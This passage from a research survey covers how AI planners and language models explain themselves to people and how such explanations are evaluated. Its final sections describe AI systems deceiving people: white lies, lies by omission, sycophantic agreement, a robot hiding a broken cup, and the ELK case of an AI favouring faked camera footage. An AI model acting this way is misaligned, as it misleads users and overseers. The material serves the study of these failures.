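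Each uncertain fact can double the number of possible models. In the paper's main example, a search robot is unsure about four things its commander may believe, which gives 16 models. To avoid searching each one separately, the method builds two models, one in which every uncertain fact makes the task as easy as possible and one in which every uncertain fact makes it as hard as possible. If the robot's plan is optimal in the easiest model, no other plan can beat it in any of the rest. If it also works in the hardest model, it works in all of them. With 16 models, the method took 292 seconds, compared with 936 seconds for handling each model in turn.

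The drawback is that people hear things they already know. The search robot tells its commander that its hands don't work, that clearing rubble takes hands, and that a certain path is blocked. The commander already knew that clearing rubble takes hands. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that this redundancy can annoy people and reduce their trust in the robot.

The alternative is a *conditional* explanation, in which the system asks before it explains. The planner could ask whether the driver has heard about the fair, then mention the roadworks if the answer is yes and the fair if it is no. That takes one question and one statement instead of two statements. Over 15 planning problems in the paper's tests, the conditional explanations contained 49 statements in total, compared with 56 for the conformant ones, but they also required 25 questions. Asking is therefore worthwhile only if a question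 is much less of a burden than an unnecessary statement.

Questions also raise an ethical problem. The answers may reveal that the plan already looks best to the observer because of something they don't know. The robot can then stop without correcting them, which Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge could count as lying by omission.

The same method can produce one explanation for several observers by treating each observer's model as one of the possibilities. But it offers no guarantee if the observer's real model isn't among the candidates, and the tests always included it by design. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) also treats the observer's model as uncertain, but assumes that the agent's own model is certain.

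### What a question reveals

An observer who asks "why not do this instead?" reveals something about their model of the task, in which the alternative presumably works. *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) uses this to estimate the observer's level of expertise.

In one example, a Mars rover returns to its base to recharge before it samples a rock, and an operator asks why it doesn't go straight to the rock. The rover assumes the operator's model is its own model with some facts left out, perhaps about battery levels or storage. It lists the possible versions of the operator's model and discards those in which the operator's suggestion would fail, since the operator evidently thinks it would work.

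The rover then looks for facts that would show even the least informed operator still on the list why the suggestion fails. These facts will also convince a better-informed operator, because in this framework learning more can't make a refuted plan work again. Here the rover only needs to explain that sampling requires a battery level above 75%. In tests on a set of rover problems, answering one suggestion took 3.6 corrections on average, while describing everything the observer might be missing would have taken about 169.

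The wording of a question can also show how much detail to give. In one demonstration, a robot puts away groceries but asks a person to place a jar of sugar on a high shelf. A naive user asks why the robot doesn't do this itself, and the explanation is that the robot can't reach the shelf. An expert suggests a specific grip low on the jar, and the explanation is that this grip would make the arm hit the table.

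This is an efficient way to estimate expertise, but it doesn't account for observers who are mistaken or who know something the robot doesn't.

The assistive robot in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* can handle both cases to some extent. Suppose a user asks why the robot can't grasp the "greenish cup". A language model identifies the object and the action, then searches the robot's records in this order:

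1. Is this a kind of object the robot knows? If not, that is the explanation.
2. Can the robot do the action now? If so, it tells the user that nothing is preventing it.
3. Has the robot located such an object nearby? If not, it explains that it can't find one.
4. Is an unmet condition blocking the action? If so, it names the condition. If not, it explains that it hasn't learned the action.

The user can then disagree with the robot's explanation. If the robot says the microwave is closed and the user replies that it is open, the robot changes its record. The user can correct only facts about the present scene this way, because teaching the robot a new object or skill often takes a specialist.

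The researchers tested the method on 40 episodes in a simulation, running each three times. It correctly explained missing objects every time and unmet conditions 79% of the time. Its suggestions for recovering from a failure were right 78% of the time. Some errors came from the robot's vocabulary. Its records listed a kitchen cabinet under the product name "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes mistook for an Ikea bag. Giving the model a dictionary of such terms raised its accuracy on unmet conditions to 92%. The study had no outside users, so it doesn't show whether the explanations helped anyone.

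All methods that start from a question are limited because people may not ask one, and in the earlier rescue study they often didn't.

### Reporting the task instead of modelling the reader

A system can also avoid estimating the reader's knowledge. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (Bishop, Stull and colleagues, 2026) studies how one worker takes over an unfinished task from another. The automatic logs are precise but record only what the sensors and software cover. The outgoing worker's report includes intentions and observations that the logs lack, but it may be incomplete or wrong.

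Their program converts both sources into a list of separate facts, matches facts about the same thing, and removes outdated ones. It records where each fact came from and marks any conflicts. A language model then writes the report from this list. One version includes everything, while another prioritizes outstanding needs and the places the next worker must go to meet them. The priorities depend on the task, so the program needs no information about the reader.

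The researchers tested this on 13 unfinished tasks that had both logs and a written report. Combining the two sources preserved more useful information than using either alone. When a language model simply summarised the same material, its reports were about as useful but contained substantially more misinformation. The researchers evaluated the reports by comparing them with the true state of each task, and nobody used them to continue the work.

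This approach seems to suit experts, who can often find what is new to them in a short report and judge whether to trust its source. A driver who reads that the main road takes 25 minutes "according to a traffic feed last updated yesterday" has good reason to doubt that estimate. But if the report listed thousands of facts, the reader would face the same problem as with a full log of the planner's reasoning.

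### Agentic interpretability

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that a language model should teach people about itself, much as a good teacher adapts to a student. A method counts as *agentic interpretability* if it has three components:

- **Proactive assistance.** The model does more than answer questions. It may offer a clarification or suggest something to explore.
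- **Multi-turn interaction.** The person's understanding develops over a conversation, with room to go back and clarify.
- **A mutual mental model.** The model keeps track of what the person knows and misunderstands, and uses this to choose what to explain. The person, in turn, develops a better picture of the model.

The model can represent a person's knowledge implicitly, such as by keeping track of the fact that they haven't heard of gravitational waves, or explicitly, as a map of what they know. Kim and colleagues imagine a conversational version of AlphaZero. It might find that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play, then choose puzzles just beyond what the player can solve alone. It could also use an invented word for a concept that chess players have no name for.

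The paper's examples are hypothetical, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge important limits to the approach. Conversation is an inefficient way to get a complete account of a model and may miss important behaviours. A method that relies on the model's help may be unsuitable if the model is uncooperative or successfully deceptive. The model's representation of the user may also change its behaviour in subtle, unwanted ways. Kim and colleagues consider methods that inspect the network directly better suited to high-stakes uses, such as auditing a model for hidden goals.

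Researchers could question a model while altering its internal workings, as neurosurgeons talk to patients during awake brain surgery. A deceptive model would have to keep its answers consistent with what the researchers can see inside it. That would make deception harder, but only to the extent that researchers can interpret what they see.

These conversations are hard to evaluate because the person's replies determine what the model explains next. Two people with the same training may have quite different conversations, so it is hard to repeat an experiment or isolate the effect of one change. Language models can partly stand in for people, but Kim and colleagues consider it essential to measure practical outcomes, such as whether developers find faults faster. It is also hard to check whether a lesson is correct when the model is teaching something no person knows yet.

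### How well language models judge what people know

Teaching of this kind requires a model to estimate its user's knowledge, and models did this poorly in recent experiments when they couldn't ask the user questions. *Can AI Guess What You Know?* (Watanabe and Ishimaru, 2026) tested seven models on the workplace chat messages of 27 people. The models used the messages to estimate how well each person knew various technologies and concepts, and the participants rated their own knowledge from 0 to 100. On average, the estimates differed from these ratings by 21 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best model, and 33 for GPT-4o, the worst.

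For comparison, if the ratings were spread evenly from 0 to 100, always guessing 50 would give an average error of 25. The models had to sort each item into three levels, which probably added to their errors, and self-ratings are an imperfect measure of knowledge. Errors tended to be large for people who had written very few messages, but beyond that, the number of messages made little difference.

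*RecQuest* (2025) reports similar difficulty with conversations where people ask for recommendations. The most accurate method identified the user's level of knowledge 52% of the time. A single message rarely revealed that level because the clues were spread over many turns.

Assistants seem to overestimate their users' expertise. *Speaking the Right Language* (2025) used an automatic classifier to assess 25,033 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot. The response assumed more expertise than the user had shown in 57.4% of them, and less in only 4.2%.

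A system can judge a user's expertise much more accurately if it asks a question or two. Cao and Huang (2026), in *Clarify User Expertise*, had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V4-Pro place users on a five-level scale from novice to expert. The models were right 16% to 22% of the time when they saw only the user's query, which is no better than guessing. This was partly due to the test's design, because the queries came from standard exam questions and their wording revealed nothing about the person asking. After the models asked an average of 1.2 follow-up questions, accuracy rose to 77% to 87% for simulated users and 56% to 77% for human participants.

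The human participants also rated the adapted answers about a third higher for comprehensibility and satisfaction than answers from a method that guessed expertise from past conversations. With simulated users, adapted answers scored only about 5% higher for comprehensibility than answers the model gave without asking anything. The human test did not include that comparison, so its larger improvement may partly be due to the weakness of the method it used for comparison. Participants also pretended to have an assigned level of expertise and to know a given list of concepts, which may have made them easier to classify than real users.

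Even a correct estimate of an observer's expertise doesn't identify which fact the observer is missing. A driver with twenty years' experience of the town is an expert but may still not have heard about the fair. For an expert observer, asking about the specific fact is likely to be more useful than asking about general expertise.

### What experts can't put into words

Asking people questions works only if they can say what they know. Experts often can't, which the philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up as "we can know more than we can tell". A driver may avoid a junction at certain times without being able to say what makes it look bad, and so may have no useful answer when a route planner asks what it has missed.

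Records of what experts do can reveal some of this *tacit knowledge*. *Reversing the Lens* (Rahman, Mishra and Hu, 2025) analysed about 350,000 log entries by operators of a particle accelerator, who tune its X-ray beam with 27 settings. The study linked settings that appeared together in the logs. Novices, intermediates and experts all divided the settings into nearly the same three groups, but the links between settings became closer with experience. A system that tested operators only on the three groups would have trouble telling a novice from an expert.

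*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could turn experts' behaviour into written advice. The study used maths tutoring conversations in which a child makes a mistake, each with a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert teacher would have given. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and developed a three-step guide from their accounts.

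Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 of these conversations and asked it to extract the experts' thinking process. They then had GPT-4o use different guides to reply to 122 new mistakes, and scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and how human they sounded. Replies based on the guide from the conversations scored 0.246 points higher on average than those based on the interview guide, and 0.675 points higher than the experts' own replies.

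In a second experiment, 456 people with no experience of maths tutoring each replied to five mistakes. Each group had between 85 and 99 people, and this time the score covered only usefulness and caring.

| Guidance the novices received | Average points below the experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o's guide, written without the conversations | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's guide from the conversations, limited to three steps | 0.46 |
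| The guide from interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's guide from the conversations, with any number of steps | −0.09 |

Novices with the last guide scored about as well as the experts, and 0.517 points higher than novices with the interview guide. Both the conversations and the freedom to choose the number of steps seem to have mattered.

It is less clear that the guide captured knowledge the experts couldn't express. It beat the interview guide mainly on caring, and the two did not differ significantly in usefulness. Its second step tells tutors to acknowledge the student's effort, and about 60% of the novices' replies began with something like "Good try". The interviewed experts had also mentioned encouragement, but their guide lists it as one of ten possible strategies. So the improvement may come largely from making familiar advice more prominent.

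A comparison with general teaching tips from two university websites provides better evidence of specialist knowledge. Replies based on GPT-4o's guide scored 0.4 and 0.6 points higher for usefulness than replies based on these tips, although the overall scores did not differ significantly.

GPT-4o also did the main scoring. On a sample of replies, its overall scores correlated at 0.71 with those of eight experienced tutors, but its usefulness scores correlated at only 0.54. The study didn't measure whether any child learned more. The method also depends on the model, since the extracted guides did not improve the replies with Claude 3 Haiku, a weaker model from 2024.

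The scores also don't establish that GPT-4o's steps describe how the tutors decide what to say. A guide can lead to highly rated replies and still have low fidelity to the experts' thinking. Researchers could test its fidelity by checking whether it predicts what a particular expert will say about a new mistake, including when the expert would skip the praise.

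## Do such explanations improve what people understand and decide?

A high rating for an explanation doesn't show that it improved anyone's understanding of the task. Researchers who test explanations on people use four main measures, and an explanation can do well on some and badly on others.

| Measure | What a researcher would ask the driver to do |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Rate the explanation, or say how far they trust the planner |
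| Predicting the system | Say which route the planner will recommend tomorrow |
| Performing the task alone | Find a fast route with the planner switched off |
| Deciding with the system's help | Look at the planner's route, then follow it or not |

The faulty traffic feed still reports the street fair the day after it ended, so the planner recommends a detour and explains that the fair is slowing the main road. The driver is satisfied with this explanation and correctly predicts that the planner will recommend the detour again this evening. But the driver follows a bad recommendation, and would still avoid the main road if the planner were switched off. A warning that the feed is often a day late would probably please the driver less, but it would help them decide when to ignore the planner.

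The experiments on rescue maps, Sokoban and AlphaZero's concepts each used a different measure from this list. Participants judged a robot's plans in the rescue-map experiment and solved puzzles themselves in the Sokoban one, while Schut and colleagues tested whether grandmasters could find AlphaZero's moves unaided. Success on one measure therefore doesn't guarantee success on another.

### Satisfaction and prediction

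In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) measured satisfaction and prediction in the same experiment. They asked 127 people to predict the decisions of a mock app that judges whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app applies a standard formula to five features: units drunk, body weight, duration of drinking, gender, and whether the person's stomach is full.

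In each of the first 40 cases, participants made a prediction and then saw the app's decision with one of three texts. One group read a *counterfactual* explanation of what would have changed the decision, such as that John would have been under the limit with three units instead of four. Another group read a causal explanation, such as that John was over the limit because he drank four units. The control group read only that John was over the limit. Everyone then made predictions for 40 new cases without feedback or explanations.

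| Text | Correct predictions | Satisfaction score | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| No explanation | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The percentages are averages over both phases. Only the difference between the counterfactual and control groups is statistically significant, and it amounts to fewer than two extra correct answers in 40 cases. Guessing would give about 50%, so no group understood the app very well.

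The causal group was the least satisfied, and significantly less satisfied than the counterfactual group, although the two groups did not differ significantly in prediction accuracy. A designer relying on the satisfaction ratings would rank causal explanations below no explanation, but prediction accuracy does not support that ranking.

Warren and colleagues suggest that people disliked the causal text because it told them nothing new. They could already see that John drank four units. The counterfactual text added a second case, with three units, on the other side of the limit. So the experiment can't separate the benefit of the "what if" form from the benefit of an extra data point.

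Warren and colleagues also describe an earlier study of a simulated app that advised on insulin doses. People who saw contrastive rules said they understood the app better than people who saw no explanations did, but they were no better at predicting its advice. Researchers can miss this mismatch if they don't test explanations with users, and a review that Warren and colleagues cite found that only 21% of 117 papers on counterfactual explanation included any such test.

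### Learning more than the data alone would teach

In 1988, the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed a much more demanding standard, with three levels. In *weak* machine learning, a system's performance improves with more data. In *strong* machine learning, the system can also state what it has learned in symbols a person could read. In *ultra-strong* machine learning, the system can teach this to people, who then perform better than they would have after studying the data by themselves.

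The last clause matters because people learn from examples anyway. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, write the benefit of an explanation as

E = τ(explained) − τ(self-study).

One group studies the machine's output, and a separate, similar group studies only the examples. Each τ is one group's average score on new problems afterwards. The system meets Michie's standard if E is reliably above zero.

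The first successful test of this standard used a made-up chemistry problem. In it, 43 cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück had to work out which pairs of substances react in a certain way. The hidden rule had the same structure as "is a grandparent of", but the invented names concealed this. A program that learns logical rules had found the rule from a few examples, and the students knew the programming language it was written in.

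Only one of the 22 students who first tried to infer the rule from the examples succeeded. The other 21 then answered an average of 1.8 out of seven questions correctly, which rose to 5.2 after they saw the program's rule. A second group of 21, who saw the rule straight away, averaged 4.3, so practice with the questions can't account for most of the improvement. Even if the self-study average includes the student who found the rule, the second group's average is still about 2.3 questions higher.

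This is good evidence that people can apply a rule they could not have found. But the students answered the questions right after seeing the rule, so the experiment doesn't show how long they would remember it. People who can't read the programming language would also have needed a translation. In a companion experiment with 78 students, those who could give a rule a meaningful name, such as "grandparent", answered more questions about it correctly. This suggests that names help too, though perhaps those students already understood the rule better.

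### When a correct explanation does harm

A later experiment on a simple game found that explanations can also make people play worse. Participants who received a machine-learned strategy within what the researchers called a "cognitive window" played significantly better than people who taught themselves. Participants whose explanation fell outside the window played significantly worse than people who had no help.

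According to Ai and colleagues, an explanation is harmful when understanding and using it takes more mental effort than solving the problem unaided. Suppose a driver has to choose the fastest of three routes whose travel times are on the screen, which takes two comparisons. If the route planner's explanation gives a correct procedure with nine checks on bridges, school hours and roadworks, the driver has more chances to make a mistake and may stop doing the simple comparison that worked.

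This danger may be greater for experts than for novices, because experts can already solve many problems with little effort. A grandmaster who sees at a glance that a move is good has little use for a ten-step procedure that reaches the same conclusion.

### A test with explanations written by language models

The explanations in these earlier studies took experts a lot of work to prepare. Ai and colleagues wanted to know whether language models could write them. They focused on picking the most informative test, a skill that applies to many tasks.

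In their main task, one gate in an electrical circuit is faulty, and the participant chooses where to test first. A good test rules out about half of the suspects whatever the result. If p is the smaller of the two shares into which a test divides the suspects, the expected information is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Participants' scores depended on how much information their chosen test would give, compared with the best test available. With eight suspects, a test that divides them four and four gives one bit of information, while a test that separates one suspect from the other seven gives 0.54 bits.

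A program learned the strategy as a set of logical rules, and language models then translated the rules into English. Three language models, which may have included some of the translators, scored the explanations. They rated these explanations above handwritten templates that had successfully taught people in earlier experiments on a game and a sorting task. They also gave high scores to some circuit explanations that ignored the circuit's structure, a critical error that the researchers found when they checked the top-rated explanations by hand.

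The final experiment had 144 participants. After practising on circuits, they solved new circuit problems, then looked for a clog in a system of water pipes and for a number in an ordered list. Forty people had only practice with feedback, 62 also received the language models' explanations, and 42 received short explanations written by experts. The three groups did not differ significantly on any of the tasks.

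Among the 56 people who had done well on their first problem, those given the experts' short explanations did significantly better on circuits than both other groups. The language models' longer explanations gave no advantage over practice. This fits the idea of a cognitive window, but the researchers describe this subgroup analysis as exploratory. They tried several subgroups, and the corrected p-values were just below 0.05.

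The study gives some reason to distrust a language model's opinion of an explanation, but nobody tested the judges' preference and people's learning on the same pair of explanations. The judges' comparison with templates covered the game and the sorting task, while the human comparison covered circuits.

### What Go players learned without explanations

Professional Go players have had superhuman programs to study since about 2017, and those programs give moves and estimated chances of winning but no reasons. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examines 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. It compares each move with the one that the program KataGo rates best.

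The quality of the moves changed comparatively little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of similar programs in 2017. Players also began to leave known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Before these programs appeared, the first new move in a game scored an average of 0.61 lower on the study's quality index than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, the gap was 0.09.

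The players might simply have memorised the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence that this is not the whole explanation:

- About 60% of the professionals' moves differed from KataGo's first choice, and the quality of these moves rose as well.
- Quality also rose between moves 21 and 50, although 99% of openings have become unique by move 21, so a player can hardly have memorised the exact position.
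- Players improved at replying to an opponent who had just departed from the program's preferred line.

These checks rule out copying whole sequences better than they rule out copying general patterns. A player who has learned from a program to invade corners early can do so in a position nobody has seen before. That counts as understanding only if the player also knows when an early invasion is wrong. KataGo also scores the moves, so players who adopt its style will score well even where the moves it rates higher make little practical difference.

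The larger problem is that the study compares the years before and after the programs appeared. Nearly all professionals gained access to them around the same time, so there is no similar group without access to compare them with. Anything else that changed around 2017, such as the amount of online play or the way young professionals train, could have contributed.

A natural experiment provides better evidence on the cause. *Computers and chess masters* reports that Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to a program of this kind, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. It also describes a study that found little change in quality of play until a free program came out in early 2017. The army players may have differed from their peers in other ways, such as how much time they had to practise, but the comparison makes it much more likely that the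 programs caused the improvement.

The timing suggests that having a program to consult mattered more than seeing AlphaGo's games, which were public from March 2016. With a program, players could try their own move, see how the estimate changed, and try another. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* notes that the programs have since become standard tools for teaching and for reviewing games. The programs don't explain their moves, but players and teachers can supply reasons, so the learning may still have involved explanation.

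Go may be an unusually favourable case. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) proposes that a machine's strategy can change how people solve problems only if it is non-trivial, people can learn it, and it has a clear advantage. Go players get a clear result from every game, whereas a doctor who adopts a machine's unusual treatment rule might wait years to find out whether it was better.

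### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

A person who makes the final decision with a system's help can follow the system's advice when it is wrong (*over-reliance*) or reject it when it is right (*under-reliance*). A change in either one may not show up in a single accuracy score.

In this invented example, the planner recommends the best route on 80 of 100 trips. The table compares three groups of drivers. A driver makes a good decision by following right advice or rejecting wrong advice.

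| Drivers receive | Follow right advice | Follow wrong advice | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 72 |
| A persuasive explanation | 78 of 80 | 19 of 20 | 79 |
| An explanation that exposes errors | 74 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 90 |

The persuasive explanation raises the number of good decisions from 72 to 79, but it also raises over-reliance from 40% to 95%. These drivers do slightly worse than if they had obeyed the planner every time, which would give 80 good decisions. Only the drivers in the last group do better than the planner would alone.

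The insulin study found signs of over-reliance. Participants tended to follow the app's advice even when it was wrong, and the explanations did not stop this. Feeling that they understand a system could make people over-rely on it more, since they have less reason to check its advice.

Examples may expose errors better than highlighted features do. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) summarises a study by Chen and colleagues in which non-experts made classifications either unaided or with an AI's advice. One task used census records, and the other used short biographies. Some participants saw which features had influenced the AI, and others saw similar cases. Only the similar cases improved overall performance. On the census task, people who saw the AI's advice with highlighted features scored below people who had no AI.

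The unaided group had neither advice nor an explanation, so comparing it with the other groups can't separate the effect of the advice from that of the explanation. The comparison between highlighted features and similar cases avoids this problem because both groups had an AI's advice. A plausible reason for the result is that people can see when a case presented as similar is not very similar, but have little basis for disputing a highlighted feature.

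### Choosing when to take over

Relying on a system that acts by itself means not intervening. Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, studied this with a simulated car on a four-lane motorway. The agent drove well in three lanes, but in the leftmost lane it either only accelerated or only slowed down. A person who knew this could take over at the right time.

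Each of the 160 participants first watched a summary of five episodes. To choose the episodes, the researchers trained a simple program to imitate the agent from a candidate summary alone. They scored the summary by how much probability the program assigned to the agent's actual actions outside the summary. Some participants saw a high-scoring summary and others a low-scoring one.

Participants then saw pairs of paused scenes and chose the one in which they would take control. Only five of the ten pairs had a right answer. People with the high-scoring summary chose correctly more often (p = 0.02), which suggests that a summary from which a program can learn the agent's behaviour is also useful to people.

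Participants didn't drive the car, though, and they had to choose one scene in each pair. So the experiment shows whether they could tell where the agent was weaker, but not whether they would take over too often or too rarely. It also had no group without a summary, so it can't show that watching five episodes is better than watching none.

In an earlier pilot, people shown a summary with collisions tended to match it to other scenes with collisions, regardless of the agent's speed or lane changes. One dramatic episode can apparently distract people from the pattern the summary is meant to show. An expert driver might notice the lane changes, but might also expect the agent to have a human driver's weaknesses.

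### Experts who correct the system

None of the four measures covers the case of the driver who knows a lane that the planner has missed. In that case, a good explanation would help the expert improve the system. Kenny and colleagues describe an experiment by Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024) that tested this with 70 healthcare professionals, who could change a medical prediction model's training data and retrain it with the help of one of three displays. One display described the data and its quality problems, another showed which features and rules the model used, and the third combined the two.

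The combined display led to significantly more accurate models than either of the others, perhaps because the professionals needed to see both what the model was doing and which faulty records might be responsible. The experiment only compared three kinds of explanation, so it doesn't show how much the professionals would have improved the model without an explanation.

It is also the only one of these decision experiments that centered on the participants' professional knowledge. Most of the others tested non-experts. An expert has better grounds for rejecting wrong advice but may also be more confident when rejecting correct advice, and the results from non-experts can't show which effect is larger.

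### Why the results conflict

Counterfactual explanations helped people predict the alcohol app's output, but contrastive rules did not help them predict the insulin app's. A machine-learned rule helped students in the invented chemistry task, but explanations of a machine-learned strategy made no overall difference in the circuit task. The experiments differ in too many ways to identify one cause for these mixed results, but two differences seem especially important.

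One difference between the tasks is how much people could learn by themselves. Almost nobody could infer the chemistry rule, so seeing it helped a lot. The circuit participants all had feedback on their practice answers, which may have taught them much of what the explanations contained. Go players also seem to have learned a great deal from feedback. An explanation adds most when it is short and the answer isn't clear from the examples.

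The other difference is the comparison group. An explanation can do better than no explanation, as in the alcohol study, or only better than a worse explanation, as in the motorway study. A designer can use the second result to choose between versions, but not to decide whether to provide an explanation at all.

Findings about ratings are more consistent across the study designs. In the alcohol, insulin and circuit studies, ratings of an explanation's quality did not match what people could do with it, whether users or language models gave the ratings.

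### Can language models stand in for the participants?

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so it would be useful if language models could replace the participants. Kenny and colleagues tested 14 models on adapted versions of five human studies, including the alcohol, census and healthcare experiments. Of the other two, one concerned people's willingness to act on advice after a loan rejection, and the other their willingness to watch a recommended film.

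The models had to use the explanations as well as judge them. In the teaching task, for example, they predicted new cases from each type of explanation. The researchers replaced the alcohol data with invented features and rules because the models had probably seen the original formula in training.

Kenny and colleagues compared how the explanations ranked for people and for models, not their scores. A model's scores can all be wrong and still rank two explanations correctly if the errors are similar for both. Suppose people score 63.6% with one explanation and 59.0% with another. A model that scores 20 points too high on the first and 17 too high on the second gets 83.6% and 76.0%, which is the right order. If it scores 12 and 20 points too high instead, it gets 75.6% and 79.0%, and the order is reversed.

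A rank correlation measures how closely each model's order matched the human order, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. The average over all models and studies was 0.65, with the highest average for the film recommendations (0.76) and the lowest for the loan advice (0.51). GPT-5 mini had the highest overall correlation, 0.88, ahead of newer and larger models. Claude 4.8 Opus reproduced the human order exactly for teaching and for reliance, but scored −0.5 on the healthcare study.

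These correlations are less precise than they look. Three of the studies compared only three conditions, which can come in six orders. A random order would give a positive correlation half the time and a perfect one a sixth of the time. Eight of the 14 models reproduced the teaching order exactly. That is clearly better than chance if the models are independent, but models trained on similar data may share tendencies.

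The human ranking may also be partly due to chance. In the alcohol study, the causal group did not differ significantly from either of the other groups. A model with a perfect score has therefore matched a ranking that could easily change if the study were repeated with new participants.

Simulated participants performed better here than the language-model judges did in the circuit study, perhaps because attempting a task with an explanation is closer to what a person does than grading the explanation is. Kenny and colleagues recommend using simulated participants to supplement tests with people, for example to decide which of several explanations to try first. They found that a model's own ranking usually stabilizes after about 100 responses, but a stable ranking can still be wrong.

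Simulating an expert observer is likely to be harder. On the biography task, the models did so well without explanations that there was little room for improvement. A model that already knows the answer is a poor substitute for a person who lacks one particular fact. Repeated responses from one model also don't reproduce the differences between people, such as one driver having heard about the fair and another knowing the lane behind the station. Whether an explanation works for an expert depends on those differences.

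## When does an explanation suited to the observer mislead?

People accept an explanation more readily when it fits what they already believe, and a system with a model of its observer can search for explanations that fit. But an explanation can fit those beliefs and still be false. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* points out that the mental models a robot uses to explain itself to a colleague would also let it deceive an opponent.

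An explanation can be wrong about the task or wrong about the system. Suppose a street fair is slowing the main road, but the planner would have recommended the detour even without the fair, because a bug makes it treat the main road as closed on weekdays. The explanation "The fair is slowing the main road" is true, but it has low fidelity because the fair didn't cause the decision. The driver may notice this next week, when the fair is over and the planner still avoids the main road.

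Researchers who study language models usually call fidelity *faithfulness*. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) follows Jacovi and Goldberg in treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since a strict pass-or-fail standard would be unrealistic. It also argues that faithfulness must be measured separately, because a model's stated reasoning can be complete and correct without having caused its answer.

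### Omissions, borrowed words and echoes

The shortest complete explanation of the Fetch robot's plan includes the need to tuck its arm before driving but omits the need to lower its torso. An operator who has heard only this explanation may later send the robot off with its arm tucked but its torso raised, causing it to topple over. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* treats such minimal explanations as lies by omission. Even a monotonic explanation might not prevent this accident, because it only ensures that later information won't change the operator's judgement of that one plan.

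A different error arises when the system describes an unfamiliar feature with the closest term the observer has. Suppose a planner has a feature that responds to delivery vans double-parking on wet weekday mornings, and its explanation to the driver is that it is avoiding "the school run". On wet school mornings, the planner avoids the affected streets, as the driver expects. The explanation is wrong on wet weekday mornings in the holidays, when the planner still avoids those streets, and on dry school mornings, when it doesn't. A driver who travels only on wet school mornings would never notice the error, because every trip would seem to confirm the explanation.

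A system may also agree with the observer because the observer's opinion influenced it. Suppose a doctor is choosing between two diagnoses and tells a language model which one seems right, with 70% confidence. The doctor assumes that the model's answer is independent and right 80% of the time. If so, the model's agreement should make the doctor about 90% sure. But if the model would have agreed with either diagnosis, its agreement isn't evidence, and the doctor should still be 70% sure. An explanation that lists only medical reasons doesn't help the doctor tell these cases apart.

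### White lies

Chakraborti and colleagues require every correction in model reconciliation to agree with the system's own task model. Without that rule, the system could tell *white lies*, which are statements that are false in its own model but explain the decision more briefly or have a better effect. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) gives the example of a personal assistant that lies to its owner to make them eat healthily.

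*Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2018) describes two teammates searching a building after an earthquake. One asks why the other is taking such a convoluted route when the old map shows a direct path through a door on the left. Rubble now blocks that path, and an honest explanation would have to list every pile. Falsely saying that the door is blocked would be enough to explain the route.

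The lie that the door is blocked counts as a complete explanation, because the plan looks optimal to a teammate who believes it. It could cause harm later, for example if the teammate needs that door to get a victim out.

The researchers asked 147 people recruited online whether such behaviour was acceptable when a human explained to a human, a robot to a human, or a human to a robot. Participants were fairly receptive to the white lie, and about 60% were positive about it when a human told it to a robot. When the listener was likely to find out, participants were no longer positive unless the listener was a robot. Opinion was polarised across all the study's scenarios, which included other kinds of manipulation. The question mentioned the lie's benefit but not its possible harm, which may have increased support.

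Participants preferred a third explanation, that the left and right blocks are not connected in the upper part of the map. This is true, although the explainer had not used it in planning. With two human teammates, only 15% objected to this explanation and more than half approved. People seem much more willing to accept a true explanation that doesn't reflect the explainer's actual reasoning than a false one.

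*Explainable Autonomous Robots* (2021) gives two further examples. In one, a robot solves a hard mathematics problem with a complex formula but explains the solution with a figure. In the other, a robot breaks a cup, buys a new one and says that the old cup was dirty. Neither explanation describes what the robot did. The figure still gives the user a good reason to accept the answer, but the story about the cup hides the breakage, which the owner would want to know about. Even the figure would mislead someone who wanted to predict which problems the robot can solve.

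### A system that reports what people would believe

A system can also learn to give false answers without anyone designing it to lie. In the Alignment Research Center report *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) illustrate this with an AI that protects a diamond in a vault.

The AI contains a *predictor*, which takes the camera's view so far and a possible series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. A search then chooses the actions whose predicted video people would rate best. Many action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people can judge them only by the video. A plan in which the diamond disappears and the camera shows a fake picture of it would score as well as one that keeps the diamond safe.

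To predict the fake picture, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a *reporter*, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People would supply the training answers for situations simple enough for them to be sure.

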